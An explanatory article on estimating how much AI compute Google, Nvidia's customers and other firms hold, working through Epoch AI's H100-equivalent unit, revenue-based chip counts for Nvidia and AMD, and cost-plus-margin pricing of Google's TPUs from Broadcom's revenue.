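# Comparing total AI compute in Google TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and other AI chips

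## What is counted, and what each company discloses

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip designed for the arithmetic of AI models, and companies train and run every leading model on large numbers of them. The two best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (Tensor Processing Units). Google long used TPUs only in its own data centres and since 2026 has also sold them to outside customers. A company's computing power, or compute, limits how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve. Company disclosures do not show whether Google has more compute than a big Nvidia customer such as Microsoft, because Google does not publish how many TPUs it has, and Nvidia reports its revenue but not how many chips each customer received.

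Outsiders therefore rely on estimates, and the main public source is Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes open datasets on the inputs to AI development. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 GPUs at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total and more than any other company. Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs (plausible range 3.1 to 4.5 million). The other American hyperscalers (the largest data-centre operators, which include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and usually Oracle) got most of their compute from Nvidia.

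### Accelerators and their speed

Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Each multiplication consists of many small products and sums, most of which don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can do them at the same time. An ordinary computer processor has far fewer of these units. An accelerator uses most of its area for them and reads numbers from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast, expensive memory beside the processor in the same package.

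GPUs got their name from the graphics chips they descend from, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. Drawing an image also means repeating a small calculation for millions of points at once, and Nvidia adapted that design to AI. A modern data-centre GPU contains many small programmable processors, each with its own circuits for matrix arithmetic, and programmers can use it for weather simulation as well as for language models. A TPU has a few much larger matrix units. Inside each one, numbers flow through a grid of multipliers from neighbour to neighbour, which saves trips to memory but makes the chip less flexible. For AI work the two do the same kind of arithmetic, and that is what makes a comparison possible at all. (Gaming cards are GPUs too, but counts of AI chips leave them out.)

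A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of two numbers. The size of a computing job is the number of FLOP it requires. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second, written FLOP/s.

A chip's speed depends on precision, or how many bits it uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less exact, but AI models still work well with them, and developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Epoch AI notes that halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at a peak of about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit. Comparisons of FLOP/s figures that ignore precision can therefore be off by a factor of two or more.

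Those ratings are ceilings. Real programs leave some of the arithmetic units idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and the share of the peak that a training run achieves is its utilisation. The four quantities combine simply:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Running 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation would yield about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. An error in the chip count causes a proportional error in this total, which is one reason it matters how many chips a company has.

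### One unit for unlike chips

Adding up chips of different kinds gives a number with little meaning, because a new TPU does several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's datasets use the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines in this way:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ an H100's)

Google's TPU v7, also known as Ironwood, can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Amazon's Trainium2 can do about two-thirds as many as an H100, so 1.4 million of them count as a little over 900,000 H100e.

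Chip counts and compute can also grow at different rates. According to an estimate summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. The compute in those shipments doubled to 2 million H100e, because the later batch contained more of the powerful models.

Epoch AI uses the H100 as the yardstick because it is familiar, and 8-bit numbers because it understands that the major laboratories now use them widely for both training and inference (running a finished model). For chips that lack 8-bit arithmetic, it uses the 16-bit rating. H100e is based on specification sheets and does not account for differences in memory, networking and software.

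### Made, sold, installed, owned, used

Statements about how many chips a company "has" can refer to different stages in a chip's life. Google designs the TPU. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns the design into a physical layout and orders production from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of nearly all leading AI chips. Some analysts count chips at the production stage by estimating how much of TSMC's capacity each customer has booked. These counts include some chips that are still in a warehouse or waiting to be assembled into servers.

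Company accounts record chips *sold*, and most of Epoch AI's totals start from these sales. A vendor books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which for Nvidia is often a server assembler rather than the company that will run the servers. Epoch AI's figures do not correct for the resulting delay, according to its *FAQ*. Getting delivered hardware *installed* and working in a data centre can take further weeks or months. Companies do not always make clear which stage they mean. In February 2026, for example, Amazon announced "1.4 million chips landed" for Trainium2, which could mean delivered or already running.

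Outside investors sometimes hold part of a data centre through a joint venture, and Epoch AI informally assigns that compute to the company that controls it. If a laboratory rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider counts as the owner. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, so figures for ownership and use differ greatly. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e in December 2025 and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used about 1.6 million. Google DeepMind's use was less than a third of what Google owned, and Google's other products and its cloud customers used the rest. Google can therefore own far more chips than other companies without its laboratory having a clear lead in the number it uses.

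Chip counts can cover either shipments in a quarter or a year (the flow) or all the chips accumulated so far (the stock). Epoch AI calculates the stock by adding up shipments since 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most others, without subtracting retired chips. Epoch AI argues that this matters little because sales have grown so fast that recent chips dominate the total. That seems right for now, but it depends on sales continuing to grow quickly.

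### What each company publishes

The table lists the company figures behind Epoch AI's estimates, most of them from Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

| Company and chips | What it has published | What outsiders must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs) | Data-centre revenue every quarter; an occasional unit count | Units by model, quarter and customer |
| AMD (Instinct GPUs) | Revenue of a data-centre segment that also contains ordinary server processors; Instinct revenue of over $5 billion for 2024 | The GPU share in most quarters; all unit numbers |
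| Google (TPU) | Total capital expenditure | Everything about TPU volumes |
| Amazon (Trainium, Inferentia) | One count, of over 1.4 million Trainium2, in February 2026 | Other models; the timing of deliveries |
| Meta (MTIA) | "Hundreds of thousands" deployed, in March 2026 | The actual number and the mix of old and new models |
| Cambricon (Siyuan) | Units made and sold in 2025, across all its products | How many of these were data-centre chips |

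Cambricon, a small Chinese designer, discloses more exact figures than any of its far larger American competitors in the table. Its annual report for 2025 lists 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold. For Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts.

Nvidia's disclosures are the most detailed of any large company's, but they still need interpretation. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. Each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, and Huang counted each piece as a GPU. If each package is counted as one GPU, as is usual, Nvidia shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs.

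Nvidia has also changed how it breaks down its regular revenue figures. For fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* divided data-centre revenue into $162.4 billion for compute and $31.4 billion for networking, the cables and switches that connect the chips. This split helps in counting chips because it separates out the networking revenue. The following quarter Nvidia began dividing revenue by type of customer, though it still gave the compute and networking figures for that quarter ($60.4 billion and $14.8 billion). In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue and all other customers for $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The new categories show who is buying but do not, on their own, separate chips from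 networking.

Companies that sell chips reveal more than companies that make them for their own use, mainly because listed companies must report their revenue. Nvidia's revenue includes its GPU sales, so an outsider with a fair idea of the price can estimate how many chips it sold. A TPU that Google installs in its own data centre brings in no sales revenue. Google counts its cost as capital expenditure, together with buildings, power equipment and the GPUs it buys from Nvidia. Epoch AI puts Google's capital expenditure at $52 billion in 2024 and $91–93 billion in 2025, and Google does not consistently disclose how much of it went to AI.

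Google's TPU purchases show up in the revenue of its supplier, Broadcom, which reports its AI chip revenue every quarter. TPUs account for a large part of that revenue, but it also includes networking products and custom accelerators for other customers such as Meta. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in all of fiscal 2025. In September 2026 its chief executive, Hock Tan, forecast $21.7 billion for a single quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Amazon's chip spending is less visible in suppliers' revenue because Amazon bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and does more of the work itself.

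Motives probably affect disclosure too, since a seller wants investors to see strong demand. Amazon, for example, rents out its Trainium2 chips, and it gave its one count of them in an earnings release that also said customers had taken all the capacity. Google now has more reason to publish chip counts. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported that Google would sell TPU systems to several outside customers and that Anthropic alone wanted at least a million TPUs. These sales may not make TPU numbers public, however, because Google could report the income within a larger cloud total.

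### Estimates and their ranges

Epoch AI started its sales database because public data on AI hardware was "fragmented and incomplete" (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). The database combines company accounts, press reports and material that commercial analysts share publicly. Epoch AI publishes the data and the code for its main models. The database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI believes all other designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute, though it describes its research on most of them as limited. The databases on owners and users start from the sales estimates, so an error in sales can pass into both, and agreement among the three is weak evidence that any of them is right.

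Most of these estimates come from Monte Carlo models. Suppose a vendor earned between $9 billion and $11 billion from one type of chip, priced between $20,000 and $25,000. Dividing the lowest revenue by the highest price gives 360,000 chips, and dividing the highest revenue by the lowest price gives 550,000. Both results are unlikely because each requires two extreme values at once. A Monte Carlo model picks a revenue and a price at random from their ranges, divides the revenue by the price, and repeats this thousands of times. Epoch AI uses the median, or middle result, as its headline figure. The 90% interval excludes the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results. In this example, it runs from about 385,000 to 515,000 chips if every value within the two ranges is equally likely. Real models have many more inputs, such as profit margins and the mix of chip generations.

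For most intervals in the sales database, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Trainium figures. A 90% interval reflects the estimator's judgement about the inputs, so if the true price lies outside the assumed range, repeating the calculation more times will not correct the result.

The order of two companies can be fairly certain even when their ranges overlap, as Epoch AI warns. For example, the ranges for Microsoft's and Meta's Nvidia chips are wide partly because Nvidia's total chip sales are uncertain, but a higher total would raise both estimates together. Much less of the uncertainty cancels out when comparing Google with Microsoft. The estimate of Google's TPUs rests on Broadcom's revenue and the estimate of Microsoft's GPUs on Nvidia's, so an error in one need not come with a similar error in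 the other.

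## Estimating Nvidia's chips from its revenue

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing revenue by price. For each quarter since early 2022 it splits Nvidia's revenue among chip models and then calculates:

number of chips of one model = compute revenue × that model's share ÷ its average price

Nvidia publishes the revenue, and its executives hint at the shares. The prices come mostly from journalists and analysts and are the weakest of the three inputs.

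### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells all its mainstream AI chips through its data-centre division. Epoch AI uses only the part of the division's revenue that Nvidia calls compute, not networking, because spending on cables and switches is a poor guide to the number of GPUs. Compute revenue also includes a little software and cloud rental, which brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI therefore assumes that hardware makes up 95–99% of compute revenue.

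| Period | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 – January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion (Epoch AI's estimate) |
| February 2023 – January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 – January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| February 2025 – January 2026 | $193.7 billion | $162.4 billion |
| February – April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $60.4 billion |
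| May – July 2026 | $89.0 billion | about $71 billion, if still 80% of the total |
| August – October 2026 | $107.6 billion | about $86 billion, if still 80% of the total |

Subtracting networking revenue before estimating GPU numbers matters more each year. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's data center revenue consisted of $43.0 billion from compute and $8.2 billion from networking, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Dividing the full $51.2 billion by a chip price would overstate the number of GPUs by 19%. In the quarter to April 2026, the same mistake would overstate it by 25%.

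Nvidia does not regularly publish sales by model, so Epoch AI estimates the mix from remarks in earnings reports and calls. For example, Nvidia said that Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the following quarter. Epoch AI also accounts for the A800, H800 and H20, weaker models that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. They made up around 15% of sales while exports were legal. Where Nvidia gives no breakdown, Epoch AI groups similar models, such as the H100 and the later H200, which has more memory.

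The quarter to April 2025 shows how the calculation works. Compute revenue was about $34 billion. Blackwell accounted for nearly 70% of that and the H20 for $4.6 billion, which leaves about $5.6 billion for the H100 and H200. Dividing by Epoch AI's price ranges gives these rough figures:

| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (Blackwell) | $23.9 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 570,000–720,000 |
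| H100 and H200 | $5.6 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 190,000–250,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 350,000–460,000 |

The H20 brought in 13% of the revenue but made up about a third of the chips. It is also much slower than the others, so an error in estimating its sales would distort the chip count far more than the total compute.

### Chip prices and server prices

Nvidia publishes no price list for its current AI chips. Epoch AI uses these ranges:

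| Chip | Period | Price per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| B200 | from late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 | from mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

Chip counts are hard to estimate partly because many reported prices are for complete servers. A typical H100 server holds eight GPUs along with ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and networking parts. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that the eight GPUs cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $34,000 per GPU. If Nvidia sold only the GPUs, dividing its revenue by the server price per GPU would give a count almost 30% too low.

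The right price is therefore Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU, which depends on who builds the server. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the servers and buy some of the non-GPU parts from other suppliers. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia made up 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The non-GPU parts of those servers would then account for less than 10% of that revenue. Epoch AI made its price ranges wide enough to cover the uncertainty instead of studying the server market in detail.

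Blackwell chips are harder to price because Nvidia's customers mostly buy them in the NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated the price of a B200 rack at $3.2–3.5 million, and HSBC estimated it at $2.6 million. Those estimates imply $36,000–49,000 per GPU, but some of this money counts as networking revenue and some pays for parts that Nvidia doesn't supply. Epoch AI settled on $35,000–40,000 per GPU, then widened the range to $33,000–42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

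Production costs suggest a lower price. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. If Nvidia keeps 75–80% of the selling price as gross margin, the price would be $25,000–32,000. Epoch AI gives this estimate less weight because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on the B200. At $28,000 instead of $37,000, the same revenue would mean about a third more B200s.

The B300 is an upgraded B200 with about 100 gigabytes more memory. At $15 per gigabyte, the extra memory costs Nvidia $1,500, which adds $6,000 to the selling price at a 75% margin. HSBC's rack prices imply a similar premium of about 15%. Apple reportedly paid more, at $3.7–4 million per rack, but it buys far fewer racks than the largest data-centre operators, so it probably got a smaller discount. Epoch AI estimates the B300's price by adding 10–20% to its B200 price range.

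### Checking the estimates against Nvidia's counts

Outsiders could test the method on 28 October 2025, when Huang gave the shipment figures mentioned earlier. The transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025) confirms that his 6 million Blackwell GPUs were dies (single pieces of silicon). They amount to 3 million packages, which is the number to compare with Epoch AI's count.

| Generation, through October 2025, excluding China | Nvidia's count | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
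|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | 8% high |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15% low |
| Both | 7 million | 6.84 million | 2% low |

The 2% error in the total makes the estimate look more accurate than it is, because the two larger errors nearly cancel out. They would not cancel out in a total of computing power, since each Blackwell GPU counts as more than one H100.

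The Hopper result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI raised its Hopper price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's figures, so some of the agreement comes from that adjustment. His figure of 4 million was evidently rounded, so comparing the model with it would not reveal a modest error.

Blackwell is the better test. The model's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, and Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that the head of a listed company would round that up to 6 million. The model's count may be too low because its assumed prices are too high. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, 2.54 million GPUs would have brought in about $100 billion. If that revenue is right and Nvidia shipped 3 million, the average price was about $33,000, at the bottom of the range for the B200. HSBC's estimate of $60,000–70,000 for a module with two B200s and a processor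 also fits a price near that level. Cheaper versions of the chip may also have made up more of the sales than Epoch AI assumed, which would lower the average.

### Dies, packages and orders

Press reports often repeated Huang's figure without the explanation. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025), citing CNBC, referred to "6 million Blackwell units shipped". Multiplying that number by the performance of a whole B200 would give twice the actual computing power.

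Counting dies also exaggerates growth in the number of chips. Nvidia expected to ship 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, according to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025), and Huang compared this with 4 million Hoppers. The 20 million figure counts two dies per package, while a Hopper GPU has only one die. Counted in packages, the comparison is 10 million to 4 million, a 2.5-fold increase instead of a fivefold one.

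Nvidia's product names have sometimes counted dies and sometimes packages. In October 2025, Nvidia called its planned Rubin rack the NVL144, after the 144 dies inside. The Rubin racks it began shipping in 2026 are called NVL72, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*, so Nvidia appears to have gone back to counting packages in its names.

Sales figures can also include orders that have not shipped. Manufacturing Dive (2025) reported in March 2025 that Nvidia had already sold more than 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs that year to the four largest American cloud companies. Even if that figure counted dies, two to a package, it would mean 1.8 million packages. But Blackwell revenue through the end of April was only about $35 billion, enough for roughly a million packages at Epoch AI's prices, so the 3.6 million most likely included unfilled orders.

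### The gap in Hopper revenue

Huang's slide also showed Hopper's lifetime revenue outside China as $100 billion. That is $25,000 for each of the 4 million GPUs, which fits the press reports well. But Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of compute revenue to the H100 and H200. That would mean 5 million GPUs at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000, which is much closer to Huang's count.

Some of the $26 billion could come from rounding, since the $100 billion may have been rounded down from a somewhat larger sum. Some could come from server parts, if Huang left them out. The L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU that Epoch AI does not track separately, also adds to the Hopper total, but one analyst expected it to bring in only $2–3 billion in 2023. Software revenue may be higher than Epoch AI assumes.

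Epoch AI may have credited Hopper with some of Blackwell's revenue, but that can explain only part of the two discrepancies. Raising the Blackwell count to 3 million at the assumed prices would take about $18 billion. Taking that sum from Hopper would cut its revenue to $108 billion, close to Huang's figure. But Hopper had little revenue left to reassign by 2025. Epoch AI puts its share at 15–20% in the first half of that year, or about $10–14 billion between February and July, and Nvidia itself gave the Blackwell figure for the quarter before.

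Epoch AI did not resolve the matter, but its Hopper total depends heavily on Huang's count of 4 million chips. Without that count, the lower prices reported in the press would have led to an estimate of nearly 5 million.

### Nvidia's results in 2026

Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, from $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025 to $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. The quarter to April 2026 is the easiest recent quarter to convert into a number of chips, because Nvidia still reported compute revenue separately and was selling mainly Blackwell chips. That quarter's compute revenue of $60.4 billion would have bought 1.2–1.6 million B300 GPUs at Epoch AI's range of prices.

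Nvidia's public statements from that period are too vague to check this against. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said in May that customers had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of Blackwell GPUs, as CIO Dive reported. In March, Huang had updated his sales forecast to at least $1 trillion for 2025 through 2027, according to Nvidia's own account of the event, but a dollar forecast can't be used to test the price assumptions as a chip count can.

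The quarter to October 2026 is harder to convert into chip counts. Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion, or 19% of data-centre revenue, close to the 20% that Nvidia had forecast in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. An estimator can still use these figures to split revenue roughly by generation, but needs a new price for Rubin, which had only just begun shipping. Data-centre revenue also includes Vera CPUs sold on their own, and an estimator who did not subtract them would count them as GPUs. NDTV Profit reported that Nvidia also shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China that quarter, so a model that assumed Hopper sales had ended would also be wrong.

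### AMD

Counting AMD's Instinct GPUs requires one more estimate, because AMD seldom separates them from server processors when it reports data-centre revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from AMD's statements that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that revenue from its MI300 chips passed $1 billion in a single quarter that spring. It estimates revenue in the other quarters from product launches and executives' remarks.

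Their estimate is least certain for 2025. In the second quarter, export controls cut off sales of AMD's chip for China, and demand for its new MI325X was weak. Their estimate of Instinct's share of data-centre revenue that quarter is 25–40%, or $0.8–1.3 billion. An MI325X could have cost anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000. If AMD had sold only that model, it would have sold between 40,000 and 130,000 GPUs. This range is too wide to be much use for measuring AMD's sales in a given quarter, but it hardly affects the world total, since AMD's $5 billion in 2024 was about a twentieth of Nvidia's compute revenue.

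### Totals, models and buyers

The comparison with Huang's figures suggests that the estimated Nvidia totals are accurate to within tens of per cent. The errors of 8% and 15% are well inside Epoch AI's usual 90% interval. The comparison covers only cumulative sales through October 2025, and it becomes weaker evidence as Rubin replaces the chips it included.

The mix of models is much less certain. Nvidia never reported how many of its Hopper GPUs were H200s, and Huang's figures do not separate the B200 from the B300. The dates are also approximate. Nvidia's quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, and Epoch AI converts them by assuming steady sales within each quarter, although sales were usually growing.

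Revenue is least useful for working out where the chips ended up. Three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Libnanews, but Nvidia does not name them. Any of them could be a server builder supplying several data-centre operators, so these percentages cannot be used as the shares of Microsoft, Meta or any other owner.

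## Estimating Google's TPUs from Broadcom's revenue and the cost of a chip

To count TPUs, Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's AI chip revenue, estimates how much of it came from TPUs and divides that amount by an estimated price per chip:

number of TPUs = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × share from custom accelerators × Google's share of those ÷ average price per TPU

Broadcom publishes the first figure and its executives mention the second on earnings calls, but nobody publishes the other two. Nvidia's GPUs have many buyers, and reporters often learn what some of them paid. Until recently Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs, so there was no market price to report. Epoch AI therefore estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of making the chip.

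### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024. Roughly 65–70% of it, or $8–8.5 billion, came from custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs, and the rest came from networking products. Broadcom had two main accelerator customers that year, Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom, and subtracting that leaves roughly $7–7.5 billion for Google.

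Subtracting all $987 million of Meta's spending may slightly underestimate Google's share of the accelerator revenue, because Meta may have spent some of it on networking products. Even adding back the whole sum would raise the estimate of Google's spending by only about 14%.

Epoch AI combines several indirect estimates of Google's TPU spending for fiscal 2025, which ended on 2 November 2025. Accelerators made up 65% of Broadcom's AI chip revenue in the third quarter, and at that share they would account for about $13 billion of the year's $20 billion. Google's capital expenditure grew by roughly 75% in 2025, and if its TPU spending grew at the same rate, it reached $12–13 billion. Other estimates attribute about 90% of Broadcom's accelerator revenue to Google, or roughly $12 billion. Analysts who modelled Google's payments directly estimated $11–13 billion.

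The lower half of the $12–13 billion range fits Broadcom's accounts better. If accelerators brought in $13 billion and Google spent $12.5 billion, all other customers together spent $0.5 billion, about half of what Meta alone had spent the year before. If Google spent $13 billion, the others spent nothing. This problem would disappear if accelerators made up a higher share of Broadcom's revenue, since a 70% share would be $14 billion. The capital expenditure method is also rough, because Google's capital budget includes buildings and Nvidia GPUs, and TPU spending may not have grown at the same rate.

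### Building up the price of a TPU

Epoch AI adds up four production costs. The first is the cost of the processor. TSMC makes many processors on each silicon wafer, and some are defective, so the cost of each working processor is the price of the wafer divided by the number that work. A larger design costs more because fewer processors fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect.

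Epoch AI calculates the second cost, high-bandwidth memory, from the chip's memory capacity and the reported price of that type of memory. The third is advanced packaging, the TSMC process that joins the processor and memory into one unit. The last covers the circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing. Epoch AI leaves out the networking equipment that connects TPUs to each other, because Broadcom doesn't count it as accelerator revenue.

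Broadcom's gross margin then turns the cost into a price:

price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

Most of the evidence on the margin comes from Broadcom. Early in 2024 Hock Tan said that custom chips could be about as profitable as Broadcom's business as a whole, which then had a gross margin of around 75%. In 2025 Broadcom consistently described accelerator margins as lower than the company's average and hinted that they were also below the mid-to-high 60s of its semiconductor division. The bank UBS estimated 55%. On the earnings call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that margins were 45–50% and said they would be fairly consistent with the rest of the semiconductor business. Epoch AI estimated about 60%, with a plausible range of 50–65%.

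| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | $700–1,100 | $1,700–3,200 | $2,300 |
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

For recent chips, the margin is a bigger source of error than the production cost. The upper estimate of the v7's cost is only 20% above the lower one, but raising the margin from 50% to 65% raises the price by 43%, so the same revenue would mean 30% fewer TPUs. A margin of 75%, which Tan's 2024 remark implied, would mean almost 40% fewer TPUs than a margin of 60%. Tan had an interest in telling investors that margins were high, so UBS's lower figure of 55%, which would mean more TPUs, deserves at least as much weight as his remarks.

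### The price of Ironwood

One semiconductor research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000, all close to Epoch AI's medians. Its v7 estimate was $8,000, a third below Epoch AI's figure. Another analyst estimated $13,000 for the v7, and The Information, a technology news site, reported $12,000. UBS expected TPUs to sell for $10,500–15,000 on average, rising to around $20,000 within a few years, according to Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom’s AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare* (2026).

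The $8,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the production cost. If the chip costs $4,600–5,500 to make, selling it at $8,000 would give Broadcom a margin of 31–43%, below even the 45–50% that Tan rejected. At UBS's 55% margin, the chip would have to cost $3,600 to make, more than 20% below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Both are possible, since Broadcom might accept a lower margin from a customer as large as Google, and Epoch AI's range could be too high because component prices are confidential. The $8,000 estimate may also date from when the chip was known as the v6p. On balance, a price near $12,000 is more likely, but a price of $8,000 would imply many more Ironwoods.

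### Which TPUs Broadcom was making

A v7 costs almost three times as much as a v6e, so the average price depends on which models Broadcom was shipping. Google announces when each model becomes available to cloud customers, but production starts earlier. Broadcom was making the v5e in meaningful volumes several months before Google offered a preview in August 2023.

Epoch AI concluded from conversations with industry experts that TPU production switches quickly from one model to the next. Nvidia, by contrast, usually sells two generations side by side for several quarters. Broadcom does, however, make a cheaper chip for inference and a larger one for training at the same time. Among the cheaper chips, the v5e replaced the v4 during 2023, and the v6e replaced the v5e in late 2024. The larger v5p went into production around the end of 2023. Epoch AI assumes that its output stayed roughly constant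 through fiscal 2025, because its bigger memory kept it useful for some work after the v6e arrived. The v7 entered production in the second half of 2025, with most of the increase coming in 2026.

Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* includes the resulting estimates for each quarter. Broadcom shipped about 500,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2024 and about 610,000 in the fourth, an increase of 22%. Their combined computing power rose by a factor of 2.3, from 121,000 to 283,000 H100e, mainly because 173,000 of the fourth-quarter chips were v6e models.

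The ranges for individual models are wide. For the fourth quarter of 2024, the 90% interval is 118,000 to 242,000 for the v6e and 184,000 to 443,000 for the v5e, which was being phased out. These uncertainties partly cancel in the total, because a larger share for one model means a smaller share for another.

### What $12.5 billion would buy

The table shows what Google would have received if it had spent $12.5 billion, the middle of the $12–13 billion estimate of its fiscal 2025 TPU spending, on a single TPU model. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives Ironwood a peak 8-bit speed of 4,614 trillion operations per second, which matches the chip's rating of 2.3 H100e.

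| TPU and price | H100e per chip | Chips for $12.5 billion | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e at $2,700 | 0.20 | 4.6 million | 0.9 million H100e |
| v5p at $6,000 | 0.46 | 2.1 million | 1.0 million H100e |
| v6e at $4,100 | 0.93 | 3.0 million | 2.8 million H100e |
| v7 at $12,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 million | 2.4 million H100e |
| v7 at $8,000 | 2.3 | 1.6 million | 3.6 million H100e |

The same money buys three times as many v6e chips as v7 chips, but only about 17% more compute, because a v7 costs roughly three times as much as a v6e and is roughly 2.5 times as fast. Google's compute can therefore be estimated fairly well without knowing how it split its spending between the two models, although an estimate of the number of chips would be very poor.

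An error in price does not cancel out in this way. If a v7 costs $8,000 instead of $12,000, the same spending buys 50% more chips and 50% more compute. At $13,000, it buys about 960,000 chips, or 2.2 million H100e. The compute estimate therefore varies more with the disputed price of the v7 than with the choice between the v6e and v7.

The v5 models provide much less computing power per dollar than the v6e and v7. At the median prices, one H100e costs about $13,000 in v5e or v5p chips, $5,200 in v7s and $4,400 in v6es. The v5p is expensive partly because it contains much more memory than the v6e, which H100e doesn't account for. The v5e costs about as much per H100e as the v5p, although Google designed it to be cheap. In 2025 the v5p was a greater source of uncertainty than the v5e, because production of the v5e had ended.

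A more realistic mix includes v5ps. Broadcom shipped an average of about 146,000 v5ps per quarter from April to December 2024, and four more quarters at that rate would have cost $3.5 billion. If Google had spent the remaining $9 billion on v6es, it would have received 2.8 million chips in total, with 2.3 million H100e of compute. That is 9% fewer chips and 18% less compute than if it had bought only v6es.

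These rough results are in line with Epoch AI's full model. Its quarterly estimates add up to about 0.9 million H100e of TPUs through the end of 2024, and its total for the end of 2025 is almost 4 million, an increase of about 3 million in calendar 2025. Most of the difference from the examples is probably because calendar 2025 includes November and December, when Broadcom's AI revenue was higher and Ironwood made up more of the shipments.

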